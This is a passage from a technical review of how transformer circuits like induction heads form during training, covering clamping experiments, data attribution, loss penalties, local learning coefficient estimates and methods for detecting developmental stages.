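| Generalise from pairs | layer 1 attends to the previous state, and layer 2 finds and averages the successors of the current state |
| Memorise, recognising the chain from single states | layer 1 averages over the sequence, and both MLPs use the average and the current state to retrieve stored probabilities |
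| Memorise, recognising the chain from pairs | layer 1 attends to the previous state, its MLP encodes each pair, layer 2 averages the codes, and its MLP retrieves stored probabilities |

Both strategies that use pairs need attention to the previous state, so a rise in previous-token attention doesn't show that an induction head is forming. A researcher also has to check whether the second layer attends selectively to the successors of the current state.

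To test the last circuit in the table, Gibson and colleagues took the averaged code from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities, so this code determines which stored chain the network uses.

Early in training, the network generalised from single states regardless of the number of chains. With enough chains, its loss then stayed almost level for a long time before the network suddenly formed an induction head. A simplified network with only a few parameters shows what happens during this plateau. Attention to the previous state and matching in the second layer both grow steadily from the start, each driven by a slight statistical bias in the data. For example, a state is a little more likely than average to return after two steps, which pushes the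 first layer to attend to the previous state. The loss hardly changes until both are large, and then drops sharply.

Gibson and colleagues removed that bias by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence. As their theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly.

In this theory, the time to form the head grows roughly as N/log N, where N is the length of the sequence, if the network predicts only the last state. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 would multiply the time by about 1.8. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the context multiplies it by about four. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because a longer Markov sequence contains more examples of what follows the current state, whereas a longer list of pairs only adds irrelevant pairs. In both theories, matching in the later layer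 develops before attention to the previous token. Gibson and colleagues caution that their formula doesn't capture the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

### Induction heads that appear and then fade

The number of chains determines what happens after the network has learned to use single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorises them and never forms an induction head. With between about 94 and 7,000, it forms one and generalises to new chains, but later switches to memorising. With more than about 7,000, it should keep the induction head indefinitely.

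The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on contributes more to the output and gets more of the gradient, which increases its lead. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different seeds, the network either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 updates. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, which supports this explanation.

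Between the thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later, the reverse of grokking. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) had already described this kind of fading. In modular addition, weight decay favours the general rule, but on Markov chains, memorising gives a lower training loss. To generalise, the network has to estimate the transition probabilities from one sequence, and a chain with ten states has 90 independent ones. A network that has memorised the chains only needs enough of the sequence to identify which chain produced it.

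The upper threshold seems to come from the network's limited capacity to store chains and retrieve their probabilities. Gibson and colleagues could not observe it directly, because a network that still generalises might switch later. They estimated it at about 7,000 chains from how long the induction head lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the head would last about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, was nearer 5,000.

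A model can generalise without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found that averaging encoded pairs let a smaller model without one work on new chains, provided that it trained on very many chains and the averaged code had about 100 dimensions or more, enough to hold every transition probability. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a network has memorised its data. To find out, the researcher also has to test it on sequences from chains it has never seen.

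In a long run with 1,000 chains, the induction head would have faded by the last checkpoint, so the checkpoint to analyse should come from the period when the network generalised. Measuring the loss on new chains at every checkpoint would reveal that period.

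## Changing the training run to find what a circuit depends on

Across checkpoints, previous-token attention, prefix matching and in-context learning tend to rise together. The curves don't show which depends on the others, or whether all three follow from some other change. Ablating a checkpoint shows what the model uses then, but not what the circuit needed to form. To find that out, a researcher has to change something during training and see whether the circuit still forms and how long it takes. Olsson and colleagues did this by smearing the keys, and Truong and colleagues by holding the weight norm fixed. Other researchers have held activations at chosen values, changed the training data or added a penalty to the loss.

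### A small task that requires an induction head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each sequence contains images of two different characters, each followed by its label, and then a query image that shows one of the two characters again. The network has to give the matching label, so after "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising a character's label doesn't help. Most experiments use 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels.

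The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. A run of a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the researchers could retrain it many times. In an ordinary run, the loss first stays near 0.69, the value a network gets by assigning a probability of one half to each of the two labels in the sequence. It then drops suddenly to almost zero as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent. The trained network also works on characters it has never seen.

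So during the plateau, the network has already learned to choose one of the labels in its context, but not how to pick the right one. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report that shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often develop a partial solution of this kind before they suddenly improve.

### Redundant heads

Singh and colleagues first removed one second-layer head at a time from the finished network. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, and removing any other head made almost no difference. On its own, this test could make all of these heads look unimportant.

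They then switched off all the second-layer heads except one. The strongest head alone still solved 98 per cent of the sequences, and the other seven together did about as well. The heads do the same job in parallel, so the rest can make up for the loss of one. The first layer is redundant too. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and two of those pass their output to more than one induction head.

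Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needs several heads to learn the task by retraining it from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head switched on throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task by itself, but later than the full network. Extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it, which ablating the finished network could not have shown.

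### Clamping one part of the circuit

Clamping means holding part of the computation at a chosen value throughout training, so that the network only has to learn the rest. Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps, the first two in the first layer and the rest in the second:

1. attending to the previous token
2. copying that token forward
3. reading queries, keys and values from the right directions in the residual stream
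4. matching the query to the right key
5. copying the value to the output

They clamped activations, not weights. To clamp step 1, they set a first-layer head's attention to the previous token to 1. To clamp everything involved in finding the right label, they set the second-layer head's attention to that label to 1. To clamp copying, they used that head's attention scores for the two labels as the logits for those labels. To clamp the whole first layer, they gave the second layer each position's previous token when it computed attention, and the original tokens when it computed values. This makes the task slightly easier than in an ordinary network, where both pieces of information overlap in the same stream.

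The table shows what happened when they used only the strongest second-layer head:

| Held fixed throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all five steps | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Step 1 | steps 2 to 5 | similar plateau and drop |
| Steps 1 and 2 | steps 3 to 5 | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Step 3 for values, and step 5 | previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
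| Steps 1 and 2, step 3 for values, and step 5 | matching | close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Steps 1 and 2, step 3 for queries and keys, and step 4 | copying | smooth exponential fall |

Supplying attention to the previous token from the start hardly changed the curve, even though this attention is a popular measure of progress towards an induction head. The plateau disappeared only when the network had a single operation left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2), query-key matching (step 4 and the part of step 3 that reads queries and keys) and copying (step 5 and the part of step 3 that reads values). Earlier explanations mostly focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The three subcircuits correspond closely to the parameters α, β and γ that Muşat and colleagues later derived for a simpler network.

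The evidence is weakest for the previous-token layer. None of these runs left that layer as the only part to be learned, so the claim that it would form smoothly by itself is inferred from runs in which the researchers supplied it.

### Why smooth parts can produce a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which training has to learn three vectors, a, b and c, but the loss depends only on their product:

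L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢb*ⱼc*ₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²,

where the stars mark the correct values and the sum runs over every combination of entries. If each vector is a single number with a correct value of 1, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

Each of a, b and c hardly changes while the other two are small. When all three are zero, the gradient is zero even though the loss is far from its minimum. Training that starts near this point takes a long time to leave it.

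For example, suppose that every number still to be learned starts at 0.1 and that clamping sets a number to 1. Solving the equations gives these times:

| Numbers to learn | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time until the product reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The loss can drop suddenly without any part appearing suddenly. When there are three numbers to learn, their product takes 80 per cent of the time to reach 0.1, then covers most of the remaining distance quickly. There is no such plateau when there is only one number to learn.

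The same model shows how checkpoint measurements can mislead. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, a researcher could set b and c to their correct values and calculate the loss to measure the progress of a. That loss curve also has a plateau and a sudden drop, because a grows little until b and c have grown.

Singh and colleagues found this in the transformer as well. They took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the induction head perfect attention at each one, and found that the remaining loss, which came from imperfect copying, fell suddenly. When they clamped the attention this way from the start of training, the network's copying improved smoothly. The checkpoint measure correctly showed that copying forms faster than the rest of the circuit, but it made it look as if copying itself had a phase change.

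Restricted loss has the same limitation, because it can't show how quickly the key frequencies would have grown if another part of the network had been ready earlier.

### What delays each subcircuit

Clamping can also show why a change in the data delays the circuit. In ordinary training, the loss dropped later when Singh and colleagues used either more characters or more labels. By clamping the other subcircuits, they found that more characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. When they clamped only the first layer, either change caused a delay, so studying the induction head as a whole could not have separated the causes.

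These results make sense, because distinguishing more characters requires more precise matching, and distinguishing more labels requires more precise copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they didn't test this. Most of the results held across five sets of initial weights, but in some of the ordinary runs, networks learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

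### How a clamp can mislead

Copying the weights of a finished component into a new network is an alternative to clamping its activations, but the result can depend on the networks' initial weights. Singh and colleagues took finished first layers from networks with three different seeds and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same initial weights as its own.

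All three first layers worked, but each wrote its results to different directions in the residual stream. A second layer with matching initial weights already reads from roughly the right directions, while any other second layer has to learn them. An experiment with fixed weights therefore also measures how well the two layers happen to fit together. Fixing the weights is reasonable only if the researcher repeats the experiment with components from several seeds.

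A clamp can also disrupt computations it wasn't meant to affect. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads normally help with copying, which they can't do if they have to attend to the previous token.

The network may also solve the task in a new way. When Singh and colleagues made one head attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels from the sequence and subtract the one this head attended to. The loss still fell smoothly, on a curve much like the one from a perfect induction head, so only examining the circuit could reveal the difference.

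### Removing and repeating training examples

Changing the data doesn't require access to the network's internals during training. Varma and colleagues did this in their ungrokking experiments, where they continued training on fewer sums. In a language model, it is hard to know which of millions of text sequences to change.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much each training sequence helps a particular head to form. They define the influence of a sequence z as

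I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where L(z) is the loss on that sequence and f is a score for the head's behaviour. Both gradients cover only the head's own weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as those weights change. The formula estimates how much f would change if training gave z slightly more weight.

Suppose a model has a single weight. Raising it lowers the loss on z at a rate of 2 and raises f at a rate of 0.5, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −(−2) × ¼ × 0.5 = 0.25. It is positive because learning from z raises the weight, which improves the head. A language model's H is too large to invert, so Chen, Luo and Pan approximate it using much smaller matrices.

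For induction heads, f is the amount by which the head's output raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. Chen, Luo and Pan scored every training sequence seen while the head was forming, about 800,000 to 1.2 million depending on the model. They then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In some runs they ignored the gradients from roughly the top tenth of these sequences, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen sequences.

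Removing the selected sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. The random changes had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to sequences selected for them. The paper describes the selected share as at most 10 per cent of the chosen stretch, but its settings list 100,000 of 819,200 sequences for repetition in the largest model, or about 12 per cent. Pythia's full training run contains about 146 million sequences, so the experiments changed less than 0.1 per cent of it.

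Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX formulas, XML files, database entries and meaningless strings of repeated characters. This fits Musat and colleagues' proof that repetition strengthens the gradient for an induction head. Random sequences are therefore a weak control, since any repetitive text might have had the same effect. In a stricter test, Chen, Luo and Pan inserted sequences that matched the selected ones in source, entropy, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The selected sequences still had the largest effect.

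### Formation does not depend on a few special examples

In the stretch of training that Chen, Luo and Pan analysed, the most influential tenth of the sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. These sequences were spread evenly, with no unusual batch just before the induction head formed. In the 14M model, the researchers replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked better than random replacements.

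They also ignored the gradients from a random 95 per cent of the sequences in that window, leaving about 51 sequences per batch, or roughly 105,000 tokens, to contribute to each update. The induction score still rose. Across the main experiments, models trained with data removed or repeated eventually reached similar scores. The selected sequences mainly affect how quickly the head forms, while ordinary text provides enough repetition for it to form eventually. This fits the model of Singh and colleagues, in which the parts grow steadily and no event has to trigger the drop.

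In-context learning changed along with the heads. Removing the selected sequences made it worse, and repeating them made it better. This is stronger evidence of a causal link between the two than their emerging at the same time in training, but the same sequences could also have taught the model other ways to use repetition. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that the experiment doesn't rule out such confounders.

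In the 160M model, the largest, changing the data weakened some induction heads while others grew stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and a study that tracked only that head would have overestimated the damage to the circuit, so researchers should measure every head. In the 14M model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

Chen, Luo and Pan also had another language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential sequences for the 14M model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text to the training data raised the induction score at the end of the analysed stretch by 10 to 16 per cent in all four Pythia models. Text based on patterns from the 160M model raised that model's score by only 2.6 per cent, so a small model can be good enough to find useful data.

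### Circuit-building data over 100 billion tokens

A head that forms sooner doesn't necessarily make the finished model better. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Should Data Teach?* by training two 1.485-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Both models started from the same weights and received the same sequences, but in a different order. One received 1.2 billion tokens of circuit-building data first, starting with examples that help with both linking neighbouring tokens and matching, followed by examples selected for matching alone using the influence method of Chen, Luo and Pan.

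They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for which lower values are better:

| Tokens seen | Ordinary order | Circuit-building data first |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 |
| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

The model trained on the circuit-building data first matched the other model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. But its own final perplexity was only about 0.4 per cent lower, and there was just one run of each kind. In three pairs of shorter runs with different initial weights, the advantage after 3 billion tokens was 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, so at least the early benefit is repeatable.

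Smaller experiments tested the order of the circuit-building data. In a 160M model, joint examples followed by matching examples gave an overall perplexity of 7.669, compared with 7.687 when the two were mixed and 7.702 when the matching examples came first. On web text, the ranking was reversed. These differences are tiny and come from single runs.

It isn't clear that the circuit itself causes the lasting benefit. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues measured a fixed set of heads, the early advantage in matching had disappeared by the end of the 100-billion-token run, but the advantage in perplexity remained. Earlier matching may have helped the model learn other things sooner, or the selected text may have been useful for reasons unrelated to induction. A third model that started with equally repetitive text, selected without reference to a head, would have helped separate these explanations,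 but the long comparison didn't include one.

### Penalising a circuit

Adding a penalty to the loss can suppress a circuit without changing the training data. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) used this approach on masked language models, which learn to fill in words hidden from a sentence. Some attention heads in these models come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure.

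The score for how well the attention weights recover the grammatical links in a sentence rose abruptly, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The model's grammatical abilities improved soon afterwards in a separate transition. Both transitions remained when Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used continuous measures, so a cut-off between right and wrong answers didn't produce them.

The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but both could follow from something else. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

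total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ discourages the heads from forming, a negative one encourages them, and setting λ back to zero partway through training lets them develop normally. Models trained with syntactic attention suppressed failed to develop the usual grammatical abilities, which supports the causal account. But suppressing it only briefly produced a better model than ordinary training did. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies during training.

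A permanent penalty alone would not have revealed this competition, because it only shows that the model is worse without the heads. The penalty can also damage a model in ways unrelated to grammar, because it forces attention from related words to elsewhere in the input. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated words, at similar distances, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing attention in general.

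### Choosing an intervention and its control

The right intervention depends on which dependence the researcher wants to test:

| Question | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Does one part of the circuit have to wait for another? | clamp the other part at its correct activations | clamp a part that shouldn't matter |
| Does the circuit need certain examples? | remove or repeat them | change equally many examples with similar length, source and repetition |
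| Does a behaviour need the circuit? | penalise the circuit's activity | apply a penalty of similar size to other activity |
| Does training need a particular head? | switch it off from the start | switch off a different head |

The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Before training, write down what each explanation predicts, and choose the measure and threshold that will count as formation.
2. Start all the runs from the same weights, optimiser state and data order, early enough that the circuit hasn't begun to form.
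3. Run the ordinary training, the intervention and the control. Repeat all three with several seeds.
4. Check that the intervention changed its target. For example, a penalty on attention should reduce that attention, and a data change shouldn't greatly alter the loss on unrelated text.
5. Measure every component that could do the same job, and ablate them in groups as well as one at a time.
6. Continue well beyond the point at which the circuit forms in the ordinary run, because a delay can look like a failure to form.
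7. Examine the finished circuit, in case the network has found another way to solve the task.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a clamped update used about three times as much compute as a measurement on an existing checkpoint, because it also required a backward pass. Total compute can still be lower, because an isolated subcircuit often forms in far fewer updates.

The modular addition transformer would be a good place to test whether later layers can develop their part of the circuit only after the embedding has formed. A researcher could replace the embedding with the cosines and sines of the five key frequencies from epoch 0. If this dependence is the main cause of the delay, test loss should fall much sooner. But these embeddings have only ten dimensions, which might also make memorising harder, so the control should use ten random dimensions of the same overall size. Then only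 the circular arrangement differs between the two runs.

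## Detecting developmental stages without knowing the circuit

Clamping, restricted loss and prefix matching all require knowing the circuit in advance. Several groups instead look for changes using quantities they can compute for any network, then work out what changed. The best developed of these quantities is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

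### What the local learning coefficient measures

Near a minimum of the loss, some changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, while others hardly affect it. The more ways there are to change the weights without raising the loss, the more degenerate the minimum is. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby, nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller.

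In a network with a single weight, w, and a loss of w², the loss is at most t when w lies in an interval of length 2t^(1/2) centred on zero. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs). For a tolerance of t = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the second is ten times as long. A weight with no effect on the loss has an LLC of 0. Making the loss steeper by a constant factor doesn't change the LLC, so 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2.

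With many weights, the volume of the region where the loss is within t of its minimum is approximately

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m − 1),

where λ is the LLC, and c and m don't depend on t. Contributions from separate weights add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. If the loss depended quadratically on every weight, the LLC would be half the number of weights, or 113,344 for the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. A lower value means that the network has fewer effective parameters, so the LLC is also a measure of complexity.

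The theory gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian statistics, the most probable neighbourhood of weights is the one with the lowest free energy, which for n examples is roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the neighbourhood. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but an LLC 10 lower. The simpler solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples, after which the more accurate one abruptly takes over. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, however, and the number of examples isn't the same as training time. The formula can't predict when a stage will occur in a real run.

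### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

No exact formula exists for a transformer's LLC, so researchers estimate it by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout training with an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues had introduced:

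estimate = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint).

The number nβ controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. For a loss of w², the average sampled loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

The sampler starts at the checkpoint's weights, w*, and repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise with variance ε,

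using a new batch of data for each gradient. This is gradient descent with added noise and a pull of strength γ back towards the checkpoint. The paper prints the step without its minus sign, which would push the sampler uphill.

The step size ε and the settings γ and β need calibrating. The estimate diverges if ε is too large and doesn't settle before sampling ends if ε is too small. If γ is too small, the sampler can escape to a better solution, which lowers the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that prevents escape and the largest β that works, up to 1/log n. They searched a grid of settings at the final checkpoint, then tested their choice on earlier ones, where estimates diverge more easily. A plot of each chain's running estimate shows these failures. Using the same batches and noise at every checkpoint makes the curve smoother.

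Estimating the LLC takes much more compute than most measures of a known circuit. Estimating it at all checkpoints of a 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Hoogland and colleagues reduced this to about two hours on Google's TPU hardware for each additional run by using fewer chains.

### Stages in two small transformers

The language model had two attention layers and no MLPs. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its LLC curve and marked a stage boundary wherever the slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then measured behaviour and structure separately, to find out whether anything recognisable had changed between boundaries:

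| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | the model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | it starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
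| LM5 | from 17,000 | no major change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible using only the current token. Removing the position embedding made no difference until then, but increased the loss afterwards.

The boundaries don't mark the start of the induction circuit. During LM2, the keys of the future induction heads had already begun to depend on directions that the future previous-token heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this in the weights before attention or predictions changed in the expected way. The LLC fell during LM3, so the network became simpler by this measure as the previous-token heads developed. The researchers suspect that interactions between heads are responsible, but haven't tested this.

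The second transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from its context. Each sequence contained inputs and noisy outputs from a new linear rule, and the network had to predict the next output. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the context. From then until step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. The LLC fell sharply over this period, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. These zeroed weights made the output insensitive to many other weights, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall. They found no major change in the fifth stage.

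Each experiment was repeated with five seeds. The first four language-model stages appeared in every run, but the fifth split further in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages. The exact stage boundaries still depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the threshold for treating a slope as close to zero, so a researcher should fix these settings before comparing runs.

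### Coefficients for single heads and kinds of data

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines it in two ways for the same kind of two-layer language model. In the weight-refined version, the sampler changes only one component's weights, such as those of a single head. In the data-refined version, the researcher computes the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. The researcher can also combine the two.

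Wang and colleagues calculated a weight-refined coefficient curve for each head and grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm. The groups matched functions the team had identified separately: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, and predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. Second-layer heads that memorised more multigrams tended to have higher coefficients than those that followed simple rules. The multigram group was a catch-all for heads that didn't fit the other types, but removing these heads tended to damage multigram predictions.

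The two induction heads finished training with nearly identical coefficients. On code, however, one head had a much higher coefficient, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, because removing that head did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

Data refinement also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit they had not known about. They used a one-layer transformer to generate data containing only the simpler multigrams that such a model can learn. From LM3 onwards, the coefficients on these data fell relative to those on ordinary text, with one of the largest falls in the first-layer multigram heads. Yet ablation showed that these heads contributed mainly to multigram predictions throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that the heads had stopped predicting some simple multigrams themselves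 and started to supply information to second-layer heads that predict more complex ones.

They tested this on nested brackets with path patching, which replaces one component's output only where a chosen later component uses it. One second-layer head specialised in matching brackets. Replacing its input from the first-layer multigram heads began to raise the loss at about the expected time in training. On brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training. The second-layer multigram heads also came to depend more on directions that the first-layer multigram heads write to, and these changes happened together during stage LM4. The evidence for the circuit therefore comes from interventions and weights as well as from the LLC.

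### Influence between training examples

The sampled weights can also show how training examples affect each other. Lee and colleagues recorded the loss on each example at every sampled set of weights. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together, learning from one should help with the other. Lee and colleagues define the influence of example i on example j as minus the covariance of their losses, so a negative value means that i helps with j. Unlike the formula that Chen, Luo and Pan used to select training sequences, this definition doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix, which is impossible when the loss is degenerate.

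Their theory predicts that influence can peak during a transition. Suppose that a proportion p of the sampled weights belongs to the old solution and the rest to the new one. The difference between the solutions then adds

p(1 − p) × (change in loss i) × (change in loss j)

to the covariance. If the transition lowers the two losses by 2 and 1, this term is 0.5 when p is one half, but only 0.18 when p is 0.9. The peak is highest for the examples whose losses change most, so it could help a researcher identify what the network is learning.

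The influence of one training example on another can also change sign during training. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear network on the features of animals and plants. Learning about dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to distinguish animals from plants, but interfered once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Briefly leaving out an example had the greatest effect when that example's influence was at its peak.

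The results for induction depended on the test text. In the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change by step 128, long before the induction heads form. But these tokens came from ordinary text, where a model can also predict them without induction. Lee and colleagues then ran a cleaner test, using repeated random tokens and their own training run with frequent checkpoints. Influence rose sharply just after the induction score began to rise, so it detected the change, but no earlier than the score did.

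They also tested whether the timing of data matters. In a 3-million-parameter transformer, they multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps at different points in training. Without this change, the induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Extra weight near the start delayed or prevented them. All runs had the same initial weights and data order, so the intervention caused the difference. Other seeds might have different sensitive periods.

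A susceptibility measures how a quantity averaged over nearby weights responds to a small change in the data. Influence between two examples is one kind of susceptibility. When the quantity describes a component such as a head, the susceptibility links changes in the data to changes inside the network. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies susceptibilities to small language models, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates them for individual tokens in a model with the five stages described above.

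### Grokking as a fall in complexity

The memorising and generalising solutions for modular addition have almost the same training loss, so the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and no attention.

For such a network with K neurons and modulus p, they derive an LLC of

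K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as K isn't too large and the neurons have no special relationship to one another. Each neuron has 3p weights but loses one effective parameter, because enlarging its input weights and shrinking its output weights to match leaves the network's answers unchanged. With 100 neurons and a modulus of 113, the LLC is 16,900. If a solution effectively used only 50 of those neurons, and they met the same conditions, its LLC would be 8,450.

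Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. They report that the LLC estimated from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation, so a researcher could look for the transition without a test set. The theory explains which solution is preferable, but not how long the optimiser takes to reach it.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the LLC alongside other measures of complexity at checkpoints of another network without attention, which learns addition modulo 53. Plotting the LLC alongside restricted and excluded loss for Nanda and colleagues' transformer would show whether complexity falls during circuit formation or only during cleanup.

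### Cheaper signals of change

The weight norm takes very little compute to measure, but networks can grok while it rises, so a change in the norm only hints at a new stage. Hessian statistics measure the curvature of the loss. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, the largest curvature and the total curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Around step 20,000, curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. Curvature also can't distinguish the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, where both have zero curvature but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

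A researcher can also measure how similar successive checkpoints are, for example by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors. A sudden drop suggests rapid change, but uneven checkpoint spacing or a higher learning rate can also cause one. Weights can also change without affecting any prediction. Comparing predictions on a fixed set of inputs avoids that problem but misses internal changes that haven't yet affected the output. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a head effectively uses, is another signal that takes little compute.

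When a change appears to happen can depend on the method used to detect it, whatever the signal. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model for 30,800 steps and tracked its preference for grammatical sentences in 67 categories. In nine categories, the model showed the correct preference only late in training. For these, one detection method dated the change to step 20,367 on average, and another to step 6,994.

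The first method splits the curve where the averages before and after differ most. If the curve rises by the same amount at each checkpoint, this difference is identical at every split, so noise determines the date. The second method looks for changes in the whole distribution of values. Manna and colleagues applied it to a slightly different measure of the preference. Testing a detector on an artificial curve with a known change would show whether its dates are meaningful.

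Hidden Markov models can combine several measurements that take little compute, such as the weight norm. They treat a training run as a series of hidden states, each with typical values for these measurements. Between checkpoints, the run stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. If the probability of staying is 0.98, a state lasts 50 checkpoints on average. Fitting one model to runs from different seeds can show that some runs pass through a state that others skip. But the researcher chooses the measurements and usually the number of states, and a circuit that affects none of the measurements won't produce a new state.

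### Separating the loss by example and direction

An overall loss curve can look smooth because different examples improve at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate the loss both by example and by the direction in which the weights move. To a first approximation, movement along direction b changes the loss on example x by

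(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b).

Suppose the loss on one example has slopes of −2 and 1 along two directions, and an update moves the weights 0.1 along the first and 0.2 along the second. The two movements contribute −0.2 and 0.2 to the loss, so it doesn't change, even though the first movement improved the prediction.

The method, called POLCA, goes as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in which the training loss curves most, leaving out any already found.
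2. Calculate how movement along each direction changed the loss on each example, with a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training and discard directions that didn't lower the average loss overall.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and find where their improvement accelerates.

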